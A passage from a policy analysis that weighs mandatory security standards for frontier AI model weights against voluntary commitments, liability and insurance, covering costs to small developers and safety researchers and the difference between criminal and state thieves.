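Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict rules could keep small companies out of the market and slow large ones, which would help competitors in countries such as China. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. After the LLaMA leak in 2023, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the two senators' letter to Meta a threat to open-source AI. He told VentureBeat (*Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*) that companies selling proprietary software would rather see open-source competitors disappear.

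A law can spare most small companies by applying only to large developers, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends. But it would then miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Lawmakers could also cover any developer whose model shows dangerous abilities in testing, but then a start-up might have to pay for a secure data centre just as it made its first important discovery.

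A security rule's effect on defenders depends on whether it restricts access to the weights or use of the model. Anthropic lets members of Project Glasswing use Mythos without giving them the weights, so a rule that protects the weights need not keep hospitals or software makers from using the model, but a ban on all outside connections would. Regulators could measure the burden by comparing how long vetted defenders wait for access before and after a rule takes effect, and what share of their budgets small developers spend on compliance.

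### Secrecy and outside research

Strict security also makes a model harder to study. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that it would slow safety research a great deal, perhaps more than work on new abilities, because safety researchers need to run many kinds of experiment on the latest model. They would wait for approvals, see fewer of their colleagues' results, and might be unable to take large amounts of data out of the system. Researchers who study a model's inner workings would be most affected, because their data can reveal the weights. The paper still argues that these drawbacks are small for a company whose technology could cause extreme harm.

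*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for stronger protection but also asks whether tight security might do harm by hiding an AI project from other countries. A rival government that can't see what is happening inside the project may assume the worst and speed up its own work.

Outside researchers can do much of their work without a copy of the weights, by sending an experiment to the developer's machines and getting back only the results. Wasil and colleagues would also put government auditors inside the companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. That would keep the US government informed but not China's, and foreign inspectors would bring their own security risks. A developer could measure how much a lockdown slows research by running the same safety experiments under its normal rules and under the lockdown. A few extra days would be a minor objection to strict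 security, but if the work took months longer, a strict rule might protect the model better while leaving it less well understood.

### Whether developers would protect the weights anyway

Developers already have a commercial reason to guard their weights, which *AI Security Priorities* notes cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. The largest companies also employ skilled staff and have reputations to protect. Anthropic delayed its next model without any law requiring it to. In a passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

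But the commercial incentive covers only the developer's own loss, and sometimes not even that. Brundage points out that a company may face no consequences for being hacked if the public never finds out. Mitch and colleagues add that a company may hesitate to spend on security when it expects its competitors not to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that the leading companies make a joint commitment to stronger security, which could reduce that hesitation without a law. But as of early 2026, some developers had made no public commitment at all, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

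Amodei, who runs Anthropic, no longer thinks voluntary action is enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic had supported transparency laws because rules written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. In June 2026 he called for binding regulation, including strong security standards for weights. He has an interest in supporting such standards, because Anthropic can afford to meet them more easily than a small competitor can.

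ARI (2026), a campaign group, and its allies went further in September, asking Senate leaders to let the government, not the companies, set enforceable safety standards. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) also calls the security of AI companies a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to have safeguards against the theft of model weights, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

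On the other side, The Cipher Brief's article advocates voluntary guidelines and shared intelligence, and CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* also calls for the government to share its expertise. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* proposes that politicians decide how much risk to accept, then leave the work to industry bodies under government supervision, as in finance and electricity.

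The history of the electricity industry gives some support for making security compulsory. For years, American utilities had voluntary reliability standards that some didn't fully follow. Congress made standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the country's largest blackout. Payment card companies wrote and enforced their own security rules, but fraud costs members of the card system money. Much of the harm from a stolen model would instead fall on people who have no dealings with its developer.

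Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Who has to comply | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

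These ratings are judgements, and Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to establish which existing rules produce the best security. Compulsory rules also need enforcers, and the office that enforces American security rules for health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose sharply.

Independent testers could try the same attacks on every large developer to show how much security a law would add. If the companies already stopped criminals as effectively as the proposed standard required, d would be close to zero and the law would mostly add paperwork.

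### Liability and insurance

A government could make developers pay for the harm caused by a stolen model instead of prescribing their security measures. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends using transparency, liability, insurance and government purchasing to give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety and security. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. In principle, a developer that expected to pay for the whole loss would choose the right amount of protection, and it knows its own systems better than any regulator does.

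Liability works only if victims can win in court and the company can pay. A hospital would have to show that its attacker used a stolen model, which is rarely clear from the attack, and that the developer's carelessness allowed the theft. A $50 billion judgment would bankrupt many companies, and a company that can't lose more than it owns has no financial reason to guard against harm beyond that amount. Insurance would help cover large judgments, but insurers have no record of confirmed thefts to base prices on. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

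Liability could still supplement a security rule, and the United States uses both for nuclear power plants. But liability could replace the rule only if insurers offered enough coverage for the possible harm and investigators could reliably trace an attack to a stolen model. Neither condition seems close to being met.

### Which thieves and which models

The case for compulsory security is strongest against criminals, because good commercial security can stop many of them and those who get through may sell or post the weights. Suppose that, of the 0.06 reduction in the earlier example, 0.05 comes from stopping criminals and 0.01 from stopping states. If the loss is the same as in that example and the rule averts a tenth of it, the rule is worth $2.25 billion against criminals and $450 million against states.

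A state thief also changes the other inputs. Courts and police can do little about the copy, so m is close to zero except for what defenders can contribute. The state will probably keep the weights to itself, which limits the harm unless it uses them for a major attack or loses them in turn, as the NSA lost EternalBlue. A law that simply ordered companies to stop foreign intelligence services would in effect require SL5, which no company appears to have reached.

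If a model has no dangerous abilities, the developer bears nearly all the loss from its theft and can decide how much to spend on security. The case for compulsory security begins when a model could enable serious harm that no freely available model makes possible. Requiring protection against criminals and ordinary insiders then looks justified, because developers know how to provide much of it and a theft could badly harm outsiders. Requiring protection against states is harder to justify, except for the few models whose theft could cause a catastrophe or let a rival automate its AI research.

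A thief can copy a model's weights during training, so a regulator can't wait for final test results before deciding which security rule applies. It would have to act on a forecast of the model's abilities, based on its predecessors and the computing power its developer plans to use. Some forecasts would be too high, making developers pay for security they didn't need. The regulator could relax the rule once tests showed that the model was harmless, but it could not protect a model after it was stolen.
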